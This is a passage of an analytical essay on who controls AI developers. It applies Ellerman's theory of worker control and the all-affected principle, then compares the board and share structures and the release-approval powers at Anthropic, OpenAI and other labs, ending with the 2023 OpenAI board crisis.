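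A developer could give its workers the votes and leave most of the shares with investors. Investors who objected would have the least leverage just after a large funding round, when the developer could go longest without raising more money. Anthropic, with $131 billion in hand, is in that position now, but a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may well need to raise money again.

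## People governed by a firm and people affected by it

Even if an AI developer could raise enough money while its workers held the votes, the workers might not be the right people to hold them. Ellerman (1990), in *The Democratic Worker-Owned Firm*, divided the people with an interest in a firm into two groups, the governed and the affected. The governed are the people who work at the firm, because they take orders from its managers. The affected are people whose lives or property the firm affects but whom its managers can't command, such as shareholders, suppliers, customers and neighbors.

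His argument for giving workers the votes has four steps:

1. A firm with people working in it governs those people, as well as managing property.
2. Nobody else is under its managers' authority.
3. The people whom an organization governs should have direct control of it, which is the right to make its decisions, usually by electing those who do.
4. A firm's workers should therefore elect its board.

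People affected by a firm get indirect control, the right to constrain or veto decisions that affect their "rightful interests". A customer already has some because she can refuse to buy, and so does a town that can fine a factory for dumping waste.

Economists often treat workers as suppliers who sell labor much as others sell steel, which would make workers people the firm affects rather than people it governs. Ellerman replies that a worker has two roles. As a seller of labor, she can turn down a wage, and managers have no authority over that choice. Once at work, she does what they tell her. A staffing agency separates the roles, since the agency sells the labor and the worker takes the client's orders.

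A harder objection is that employees consent to their employer's authority. A nurse who signs an employment contract has agreed to take orders, and she can quit. Ellerman answers that defenders of monarchy, and even of slavery, also appealed to consent. In his view, a government is democratic only if its people delegate authority to representatives who act in their name, and an employer doesn't act in its employees' name. He puts employment in the same category as "charter cities", whose residents move in voluntarily, have no vote and can leave when they like. Anyone who thinks those residents should have a vote needs to explain why employees shouldn't. One answer is that it is easier to leave a job than a city. But then a worker's claim to a vote would depend on how hard it was to find another job, and sought-after AI engineers would have one of the weakest claims.

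The argument has a bigger gap in the step from being governed by a firm to controlling everything it does. Taking orders at work is a good reason to have a say in who gives them. But releasing an AI model may barely change anyone's working day, while it could greatly affect people outside the firm. It is not obvious why the engineers' view of the risk to those people should prevail because the engineers are subject to management.

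Ellerman can reply that somebody has to make the decision, and that outsiders' indirect control is meant to protect them. His case for workers' votes therefore depends on indirect control working, which is the part of his argument he develops least. He acknowledges that markets can fail to protect outsiders from pollution, monopolies and products they don't understand, and that governments then often step in. But he sets these difficulties aside because his subject is who should hold direct control.

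### Seats for outsiders

Ellerman objects to the idea of protecting outsiders by giving their representatives seats on the board, because only one group can have a majority, which he calls the "law of one majority". If workers, customers and neighbors each elect three of nine directors, any two groups can outvote the third. If workers elect five of seven and neighbors elect two, the neighbors lose whenever the workers' directors vote together. He concedes that a minority seat may bring useful information, but he thinks outsiders would still depend for protection on the contracts and regulation they had without the seats.

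Ellerman and Gonza add a practical objection, asking how the world's iPhone owners would choose their representatives on Apple's board. They think customers do better in a competitive market, where they can switch to another company.

Public ownership wouldn't satisfy Ellerman either. Post office workers in a democracy can vote for the government that appoints their boss, but they do so as citizens, along with millions of people who don't work there. On his view, a nationalized AI developer would have the same defect as an investor-controlled one, because the votes would belong to people its managers don't govern.

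The law of one majority is arithmetically correct, but Ellerman concludes too much from it, because his conclusion depends on each group voting as a block. If the five worker-directors split three to two over a risky release, the neighbors' two directors can decide the outcome. A company's charter can also give a minority of directors a veto, like the one United Airlines' two union directors shared over board approval of a merger. Board seats can't give every group direct control, but with the right voting rules they can give a group the indirect control that Ellerman says affected people should have.

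### A say for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists would give affected people more than a veto. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. This is called the all-affected principle, and a version of it appears in Roman law. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that most contributors to their book would also apply it to organizations other than governments, including companies.

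Ellerman's rule is closer to the rival all-subjected principle, which gives the vote to everyone an authority can command. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) gives the example of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

It is usually clear who is subject to an authority, but it can be very hard to tell who is affected by it. Suppose a developer can use its spare computing power either to detect fraud or to search for a malaria drug. If it chooses fraud detection, bank customers gain and malaria patients miss out. If only people whose situation changed could vote, the electorate would depend on the outcome, so nobody could list the voters until after the vote. Including everyone whom any of the options might affect would avoid this problem, but the developer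 could use the same resources for almost anything, so almost everyone might be affected.

The political theorist Robert Goodin accepted this conclusion in 2007. In principle, he wrote, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this is impractical and suggested looking for the best approximation. Lagerspetz objects that the principle then can't be used to decide where to draw the boundary, which was its original purpose.

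Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which a million others can vote. Goodin had argued that people with no stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. But random votes wouldn't cancel exactly. With a million of them, the gap between the two sides is often around 1,000, so the affected group would lose about one time in six even if it were unanimous. Lagerspetz points out that people with no stake don't vote at random, because they have prejudices and opinions about how others should live. If just 51 percent of them voted the same way, their margin would be 20,000 votes.

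Votes could instead depend on how much a person has at stake. Dahl worried that this would give more influence to people who pay more tax. At an AI developer, an investor with $1 billion in shares could claim more votes than a thousand people who each stood to lose $10,000 to fraud, so the principle might return control to the shareholders. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, attribute one alternative to Goodin and Tanasoca. Everyone would get the same total voting power and could divide it among decisions as they liked. A person could then use most of hers on decisions about the one AI system she relied on. That avoids favoring the rich, but someone would still have to decide which questions to put to a vote.

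Someone also has to decide who is affected. Lagerspetz explains that voting on it doesn't help, because we would first have to decide who could vote, and a vote on that would raise the same question again.

The principle is more useful if it requires less. Fung and Gray describe using it as a "tripwire". If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the remedy may not be a vote. They also count weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a law that makes decision-makers review the effects on outsiders. In this form, the principle requires something quite similar to Ellerman's indirect control.

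### A cooperative that votes to pollute

Suppose a chemical cooperative has 100 members, and treating its waste would cost $1 million a year. If it dumps the waste in a river instead, 3,000 people downstream each lose $1,000 a year through illness and spoiled water, for a total of $3 million. Dumping saves each member $10,000 a year. Even a member who lives downstream gains $9,000 overall, so all 100 vote to dump.

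The cooperative passes the control-rights test, but Ellerman would still say that it had no right to dump the waste. He compares a firm to a town, which can govern itself but can't do whatever it wants to the next town. He also holds that the people who work in a firm are jointly responsible for the bad results of their work as well as the good ones, which suggests that the cooperative should compensate the residents. If it had to pay them $3 million, dumping would cost each member $30,000 to save $10,000, and the members would vote to treat the waste. This remedy works only if the residents can prove who harmed them and the cooperative can pay.

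The results change if treatment costs $5 million a year. The table assumes that everyone votes for whatever leaves them better off.

| Rule | Treatment costs $1 million | Treatment costs $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the workers vote | Dump | Dump |
| Workers and residents have one vote each | Treat | Treat |
| Votes in proportion to money at stake | Treat, by 3 to 1 | Dump, by 5 to 3 |
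| Residents have a veto | Treat | Treat, or dump and pay the residents |
| The cooperative must pay for the harm | Treat | Dump and pay $3 million |

Proportional voting best fits the idea that influence should match how much a decision affects you. But when treatment is expensive, it leaves the residents with a polluted river and no compensation. A veto protects them better, because they can insist on treatment or accept a payment instead. A payment of between $3 million and $5 million would leave both sides better off. Ellerman says the veto might be collective or perhaps individual. If each of the 3,000 residents had a veto, any one of them could hold out for most of the money. A collective veto avoids that, but the residents would need someone to exercise it for them.

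### Users and strangers

Suppose a blind woman has spent years setting up one AI system to read her mail, manage her bank accounts and deal with her doctors, and the developer decides to withdraw it. Ellerman would class her as a customer, protected by her ability to switch to a competitor. But switching might take her a year, while an engineer at the developer might find another job in a month. The developer can also refuse her requests and suspend her account, which looks a little like governing her, but it can't tell her how to spend her day, so she isn't governed in Ellerman's sense.

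The developer has a lot of power over her, even though it has no authority to give her orders. Gray, as he and Fung describe his position, thinks people subject to power should have influence over how it is used, so that they can protect themselves when someone else dominates the relationship. On that view, she has a claim to influence, but a vote would be a poor way to satisfy it. If the developer had 500 million users, her vote would almost never matter, and most of the other users might prefer the company to spend the money on a newer model. A rule requiring a year's notice and help moving her records to a competitor would do much more for her.

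People who don't use the product have even less protection. Suppose a man in Kenya loses his savings to a swindler who used an American model to imitate his daughter's voice. He was never the developer's customer, so he couldn't have protected himself by refusing to buy. Ellerman would rely on government regulation to protect him, but the US government is best placed to regulate the developer, and he can't vote for it. Dahl mentions a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

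The all-affected principle explains why the man's position is unfair better than Ellerman's theory does. But it doesn't lead to a workable vote, because nobody knows before the release whom the swindlers will call. The people who would lose from a delay, such as a patient whose illness the model might have diagnosed, are just as hard to identify. Compensation afterward may not help if the swindler has vanished and a court won't hold the developer responsible. The man needs someone who can act for people like him before the release, such as a public body with the power to stop it.

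### A developer with very few workers

An AI developer may eventually use its own systems to do most of its work. Suppose a developer has 5,000 workers, all members with equal votes, and automation reduces them to 50 while the number of people its models affect grows tenfold. The firm passes the control-rights test throughout, although by the end a majority of just 26 workers can choose its board.

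Everyone who works at this firm has a vote, unlike at the firm where only 60 of the 200 workers are members, so Ellerman's up-or-out rule would make no difference here.

The members could even vote for each reduction. If a bare majority can replace everyone else with software and divide the savings, 5,000 members could become 2,501, then 1,251 and, after seven votes, 41. Sensible members would foresee this and might refuse the first proposal, and the plywood cooperatives did protect their members' jobs. But a member who expected to remain after every vote would have a strong financial reason to vote yes.

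Ellerman argues that only people can be responsible for anything, and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. He would therefore hold the 50 remaining workers responsible for everything the AI systems did, and would not count the systems among those the firm governs. If AI systems ever counted as persons, his argument would instead include them among the governed, since they would be taking orders, and they would make up nearly the whole electorate.

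The extreme case is a firm with no workers. Ellerman discusses an "uninhabited" company, which merely owns assets that stand idle or that others rent. He says its shareholders would be concerned only with managing things, so the question of democracy wouldn't arise. He was thinking of a company that does very little, but an automated AI developer might have no one to govern and still affect a billion people. His democratic principle wouldn't determine who should control such a developer, and people outside it would have only their indirect control to rely on.

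Workers with votes might not want to share them with outsiders before that point. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, observes that people who can vote tend to resist extending the vote to others, because doing so dilutes their own. Once middle-class people in nineteenth-century Britain had the vote, they wanted to protect institutions they had previously attacked.

### Whether worker-controlled firms pollute less

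Pollution is the harm to outsiders that researchers have studied most in connection with workers' control, but the evidence is thin. Many writers have claimed that cooperatives are greener by nature because concern for the community is one of the movement's official principles. According to *Eco-Innovation in Worker Cooperatives and Investor-Owned Industrial Firms* (Basterretxea, Fernández-Sainz and colleagues, 2024), some influential papers only conjectured this, and later papers cited them as evidence. Basterretxea and colleagues found no earlier research on the environmental performance of worker cooperatives, and most of the existing studies were of farm cooperatives in China.

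Basterretxea and colleagues used a 2021 survey of 718 industrial establishments in the Basque Country, 57 of them worker cooperatives, to examine whether each had introduced any innovation with environmental benefits in the previous three years. About 74 percent of the cooperatives had, compared with 53 percent of the others.

The cooperatives' size may explain some of this apparently large advantage, since they were about twice as big on average and larger establishments were more likely to innovate. The survey also measured improvements over a firm's own past, so a dirty factory that cleaned up a little would count and one that had always been clean might not. Cooperatives and other establishments hardly differed in reducing soil, water, air and noise pollution. About 8.8 percent of cooperatives (only five) reported a reduction, against 7.7 percent of other establishments.

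Basterretxea and colleagues found that, among the establishments that had innovated, being a cooperative had no significant effect on any type of environmental benefit once they controlled for size, exports, research spending and other factors. They did not run the same analysis on the whole sample, so cooperatives could still be more likely to make some improvement in the first place. They also note that the cooperatives did as well as other firms despite having more trouble financing innovation.

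The firms' own explanations fit Ellerman's view that outsiders need protection that comes from outside the firm. Over 70 percent of the innovating establishments said existing environmental regulation was a reason they innovated. Voluntary initiatives mattered to 60 percent of the cooperatives and 63 percent of the others, so there is no sign that members' goodwill gave the cooperatives an extra motive.

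Studies of firms where workers have a voice but not control have had conflicting results. Nadel and Savès (2025), in *Corporate governance and ecological investments. The case of French industry*, analyzed whether 1,788 French manufacturing establishments with more than 20 employees made ecological investments and, separately, how much they invested. Formally including employees and outside groups in decisions had no positive correlation with ecological investment. This is weak evidence against giving board seats to either workers or outsiders, though a correlation can't show what would happen if either group had a majority.

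Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, reached a more favorable conclusion about Germany, finding that a strong employee voice in corporate governance was a key factor in reducing companies' environmental impact. Their method identifies combinations of conditions that tend to occur with a good result. It helps show how factors work together, but it doesn't estimate how much pollution an extra employee director would prevent.

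*Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) has the design best suited to showing cause and effect. French companies gained employee directors at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare companies before and after the change. Companies with employee directors became more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, especially if those directors sat on the pay committee. The researchers also found that tying pay to these goals improved companies' social and environmental performance. However, social performance can include how a company treats its own staff, so it is unclear how much outsiders benefited.

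None of these companies gives workers a majority. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* concludes that codetermination today mostly lets workers and employers share information and gives workers some influence over their immediate conditions. Such limited power is unlikely to have a large effect on pollution.

Workers may do the most about harms that affect them. *Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (2002) found a strong link in German data between the activity of works councils, which represent a workplace's employees, and investment in the *local* environment. The link was strongest where the council dealt with environmental matters. Employees often live near the plant and breathe the same air as its neighbors. Employees who own shares also seem to focus on their own welfare when they respond to their employer's environmental and social record,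 according to HEC Paris' *Employees Value ESG Only When It Affects Them*.

This is discouraging for the man in Kenya because an AI engineer who votes to delay a model gets very little of the benefit, whereas a chemical worker who votes to clean up a local river also protects her own children. No study here examines whether worker-controlled firms make products that are safer for people who never buy them. Such a study would be the closest comparison to an AI safety decision.

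### How much workers would have to care

Suppose tests suggest a 1 percent chance that a new model will do $10 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $100 million. Fixing the problem would delay the release and cost the developer's 1,000 worker-members $50 million, or $50,000 each. The delay is worthwhile overall. But if the damage would be spread over the whole country, a member's share of the expected loss might be less than a dollar, and purely selfish members would vote to release the model without the fix.

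A little altruism would change the result. A member who thought her vote might be decisive would choose the delay if she valued a stranger's dollar at more than one two-thousandth of her own, because her $50,000 loss is one two-thousandth of the $100 million at stake for outsiders. A single owner who would lose the whole $50 million would have to value a stranger's dollar at more than half of his own. Spreading the votes and the cost over many people therefore makes an expensive safety decision much easier to support. If automation reduced the membership to 50, each member would lose $1 million, and the threshold would rise to one hundredth.

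This is probably the best argument that workers' votes could help outsiders, but it works equally well for any large group of voters with small stakes, including small shareholders. It also depends on people caring 1,000 times as much about 1,000 strangers as about one, and most of us don't. And members with a lot of equity would still lose far more from a delay than other members.

Workers, unlike small shareholders, know about the danger. If they elect the board, a manager who ignores their warnings risks losing his job. But they could also use their votes to remove a manager they found too cautious. A developer that passes the control-rights test could therefore release a model that a developer failing the test would hold back. An outsider who learns that workers elect the board knows who can overrule the managers, but she still has to find out whether the workers want to protect her and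 who can stop them if they don't.

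## Who controls safety decisions at AI developers

No leading AI developer passed the control-rights test in late 2026. At each of them, founders, trustees or a nonprofit foundation can choose most of the directors, and employees don't choose any in their role as workers. The developers differ in who could stop the release of a dangerous model. Two of them have a separate body that is meant to put the public's interest ahead of profit.

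### Two elections at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects four of the company's seven directors, and the shareholders elect the other three. The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

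Anthropic's founders control the shareholders' election. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. Holders of Class A, the ordinary stock that the public can buy, split the other 49.9 percent. Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company.

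A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can win a general shareholder vote against everyone else. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split the way the Class A votes do, much like mirrored voting in an ESOP. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule would matter mainly if one left or abstained.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days, but the trust's share has no end date. The trust would then still elect four directors, and ordinary shareholders would gain control of the other three seats. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until then and the trust to run it afterward.

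Anthropic's public offering still raised about $81 billion before the underwriters took up extra shares, and the stock closed its first week above the $83 offering price. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company, in a class of stock with no ordinary votes. So at least one AI developer can raise enormous sums from investors who get almost no control, although this doesn't show that they would have accepted control by its workers. Some of these investors also have other protection, since Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, have contracts that set conditions on its financing and on what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure the company.

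### What the trust could do about a dangerous model

The trustees do not approve models. Anthropic says in its filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. When Anthropic set up the trust, it gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

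It is less clear who makes the final decision on a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. Presumably the executives decide and the board can overrule them, as in an ordinary company.

Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that the executives plan to release a model on Friday, and that it could help an amateur break into hospital computer systems. The trustees can advise against the release. If the executives go ahead, the trustees can urge the four directors they elected to step in. If those directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who could outvote the remaining three and order the chief executive to stop, or replace him. These powers are great but would be hard to use in four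 days. The trust is more likely to influence a decision that takes months, or to get its way because the executives know it could use these powers.

The trust can also lose its majority of four seats out of seven. Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval, without which the trust can fill only three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four seats was vacant shortly before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the three others had agreed on a release, they could have approved it over the objections of every director the trust had elected.

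Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so it is closer to safety decisions than its formal powers suggest. Neither is an AI researcher. The four trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. That seems fair, though if the company's own safety staff object to a launch, a generalist can still ask why.

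An older doubt is whether the trust could survive a serious conflict. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. The post by loops found no such power in the charter in force before the listing, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share. The post concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is still not public.

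### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the equity and can appoint and remove every director. The investors and employees who own the rest elect no directors, just as the 55 percent stake held by United Airlines employees carried no votes for directors.

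OpenAI has put in writing more clearly than Anthropic has who decides on releases. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But a Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds.

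In the hospital example, this committee could order OpenAI to stop on Tuesday, whereas Anthropic's trustees might first have to replace some directors. The committee would still have to learn of the danger in time, largely from the company it oversees, and be willing to act.

Whether the OpenAI Foundation would be willing to remove the company's directors depends on who sits on the Foundation's own board. Jesse Fried, a scholar of corporate governance, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are not really any more constrained than they were in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and soon took him back. Fortune adds that Altman selected the company's current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. The people who could remove the company's directors for neglecting safety are therefore mostly those directors themselves.

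Two Foundation directors who work on safety have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She also worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits", and points out that companies publish too little for anyone to know how well they govern themselves.

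OpenAI made these commitments in a memorandum with California's elected attorney general, who therefore has a basis for objecting if OpenAI ignores them. This is the closest either company comes to a public vote. It gives Californians no direct say over any particular model, and it does nothing for people who live elsewhere, such as the man in Kenya who lost his savings to a swindler.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

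The other large American developers have no trust or foundation that picks directors. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. An engineer at any of these companies who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to persuade the managers, a board that the founders can replace, or the founders.

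Founders often control technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is the unusual part of its structure.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can stop a release | Whether staff or the public elect anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
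| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders can decide the other three | Executives, and the board above them | Only as shareholders, and the founders can outvote them |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The chief executive or a delegate, and the Foundation's safety committee | No |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with a majority of votes held by two founders | Executives, and Alphabet's board | Only as shareholders, and the founders can outvote them |
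| Meta | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Zuckerberg | Executives, and the board | Only as shareholders, and Zuckerberg can outvote them |
| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX's shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Musk | Executives, and SpaceX's board | Only as shareholders, and Musk can outvote them |

### Staff equity and the employees' special stock

AI developers commonly pay staff partly in options or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. The employee earns, or "vests", the shares by staying at the company, often over four years. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic receives 8,000 units that vest evenly over four years, and the share price stays at $83. She gets 2,000 shares a year, worth $166,000. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 4,000 shares and loses the rest.

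This is not an ESOP, even if everyone at the company takes part, because no trustee holds the engineer's shares for her. Once they vest, she can sell them, and if they are Class A shares she can vote them on anything ordinary shareholders decide, including the election of three directors. That gives her more say than a participant in a private company's ESOP, who usually can't vote for directors. But the founders would outvote her even if every other shareholder voted with her.

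An employee who owns shares in an AI developer directly lacks some of an ESOP's protections. ERISA, the pension law, does not require anyone to manage her shares prudently. The company can grant a star researcher a hundred times as much stock as a receptionist, while an ESOP typically allocates shares by pay and length of service. When people leave a private ESOP company, the company buys back their shares, which helps keep the stock with the workforce. A former Anthropic employee can keep her shares and votes for life, or sell them to a pension fund. So even if a developer's staff owned most of its voting stock today, its staff in ten years might own very little of it.

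Anthropic also issues Class E shares to employees other than the co-founders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have no economic value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Those matters don't include electing directors, all of whom the founders and the trust can elect. A Reuters report from before the filing, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described the planned stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI says the shares carry votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

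If Mowshowitz is right, Class E gives the staff real power, though of an odd kind. The employees can't start anything or choose anyone, but the founders would need their agreement to get past the trust. This is indirect control in Ellerman's sense. He would give workers direct control of a firm and leave the people it affects with a veto. Anthropic has nearly reversed this, since a trust set up for humanity's benefit elects most of the board and the workers have a limited vote. (Humanity, of course, does not elect the trustees.)

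It also means that the people who could overrule the trust include those with the most money at stake. At the offer price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, so a delay that cut the price by 5 percent would cost a founder $1 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce that loss to $200 million. They could keep the pledge and still have a say in how to vote the Class F share, since a founder would retain that say even after giving away 98 percent of their stock, according to Lichtenberg. They probably can't all give away everything, because the plan that Business Standard described applied only as long as three founders kept a minimum number of shares. Employees have made no such collective pledge, and their ordinary shares would also fall in value.

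### Trustees for employees and trustees for humanity

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, like an ESOP's trustee, use special powers over a company to choose directors for the benefit of people who had no part in appointing the trustees. Someone who thinks an ESOP is a poor substitute for workers' control might therefore think the Trust is a poor substitute for public control.

ESOP participants are better protected in one important way, because they have rights they can enforce. Each participant has an account in her own name, and ERISA lets her sue if the trustee manages it carelessly. United's employees lost their suit against State Street, but a court did consider their claims. Participants also vote on mergers, although the trustee's votes on unallocated shares can outweigh theirs.

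The Harvard forum explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. It therefore has no participants. The man in Kenya has no account with it, no vote on its decisions and no obvious grounds for suing the trustees if they elect directors who ignore fraud.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty, and at a listed company they need stock worth at least $2 million, or 2 percent of the shares if that is less. An early engineer with $40 million in shares of a listed company could therefore sue on the public's behalf, but people affected by the company's conduct could not sue unless they held enough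 stock.

An ESOP trustee's duty is also much narrower than that of Anthropic's trustees. An ESOP trustee who gets an offer for the company must protect retirement benefits and ignore wages. This is sometimes harsh, but a judge can check it by comparing the price with an appraisal. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. If a model would probably speed up drug research but also help some criminals, the trustees could elect directors who would release it or directors who would hold it back, and defend either choice as serving humanity. A duty that broad lets trustees respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but makes it very hard to prove that they have failed in it.

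Anthropic's trustees are more independent than a typical ESOP trustee. At a typical ESOP company, the board picks the trustee, and the trustee then reelects the board. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and only have to notify the board's nominating committee. They are also supposed to have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI is closer to the ESOP pattern, because the Foundation's directors and the company's directors are mostly the same people.

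Still, the trust has some ties to Anthropic's management. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped select the first trustees. In August 2026 one trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive, according to Kahn. There is no sign that this was improper, but a trustee who hopes to work at the company has a motive to stay on friendly terms with its executives.

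The trust has also indirectly weakened another check. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

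### The case for trustees whom nobody elects

In arguing for the trust, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that benefit corporation status allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to put the public interest first. Anthropic wanted its directors to have that accountability and incentive when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond it.

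The best argument against making the trustees accountable to voters is that every practical electorate has a flaw. Shareholders and employees with stock lose money from a delay. An election among everyone the models affect might include most of the world, and few of those voters would have time to learn about the risks of a particular model. A trustee with no shares can support an expensive delay without losing money herself.

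Central bankers are a useful comparison for Anthropic's trustees, one of whom, Ben Bernanke, used to run the US Federal Reserve. Central bankers can raise interest rates shortly before an election partly because voters can't dismiss them for it, and most economists think that is good. But the president nominates the Fed's governors, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change the law they work under. No elected official helps choose Anthropic's trustees. The comparison is a good argument for protecting trustees from pressure once they are in office, but not for letting them appoint each other.

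The small number of trustees makes self-appointment riskier. Four of the five trustee positions were filled at the time of the final prospectus, so three people made a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Three of them could therefore keep each other in office for decades, choose most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and decline to renew a colleague who wanted to confront the company's managers.

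Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Fried makes a similar point about OpenAI. He doesn't expect its present directors to do anything crazy soon, but he thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, so its designers should imagine less congenial successors. He gives the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as an example of what can happen when they don't.

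Voters can usually correct a bad choice at the next election. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees are the people most likely to be able to correct a bad choice by Anthropic's trustees. That power might save the company from a foolish or captured trust, but a majority with a lot of stock could equally use it to get rid of a trust that was doing its job. Nobody outside the company would have a vote on which of these was happening.

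Insulation also doesn't help trustees learn what is happening inside the company. Anthropic's staff know which tests a model failed and who argued for ignoring the results, while the trustees know only what the company tells them and what employees are willing to pass on. OpenAI's safety committee has the same problem, although it can act faster once it is informed. Both safeguards are meant to be free of the staff's financial interests, but they still depend on the staff to report problems.

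## How AI developers' employees have used their influence

Employees at AI developers don't elect directors in their role as workers, so they have no voting record to show how they would handle a safety decision. They have influenced their employers in other ways. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned a decision by a board that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Most collective action by AI employees since then has favored more caution, but far fewer employees have taken part.

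### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit board had complete formal control of OpenAI. It answered to no shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone. On November 17, it dismissed Sam Altman. In an announcement quoted in the web book *Neuron Makers*, the board accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI's commercial arm, got about a minute's notice.

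OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake that weekend because they were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The sale eventually closed in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million.

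By Monday morning, employees were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to headlines listed in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed a letter making that threat. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who left, which made the threat much less risky. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said he deeply regretted doing so. The prospect of losing so many staff forced the board to give way, according to Fortune (2023). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

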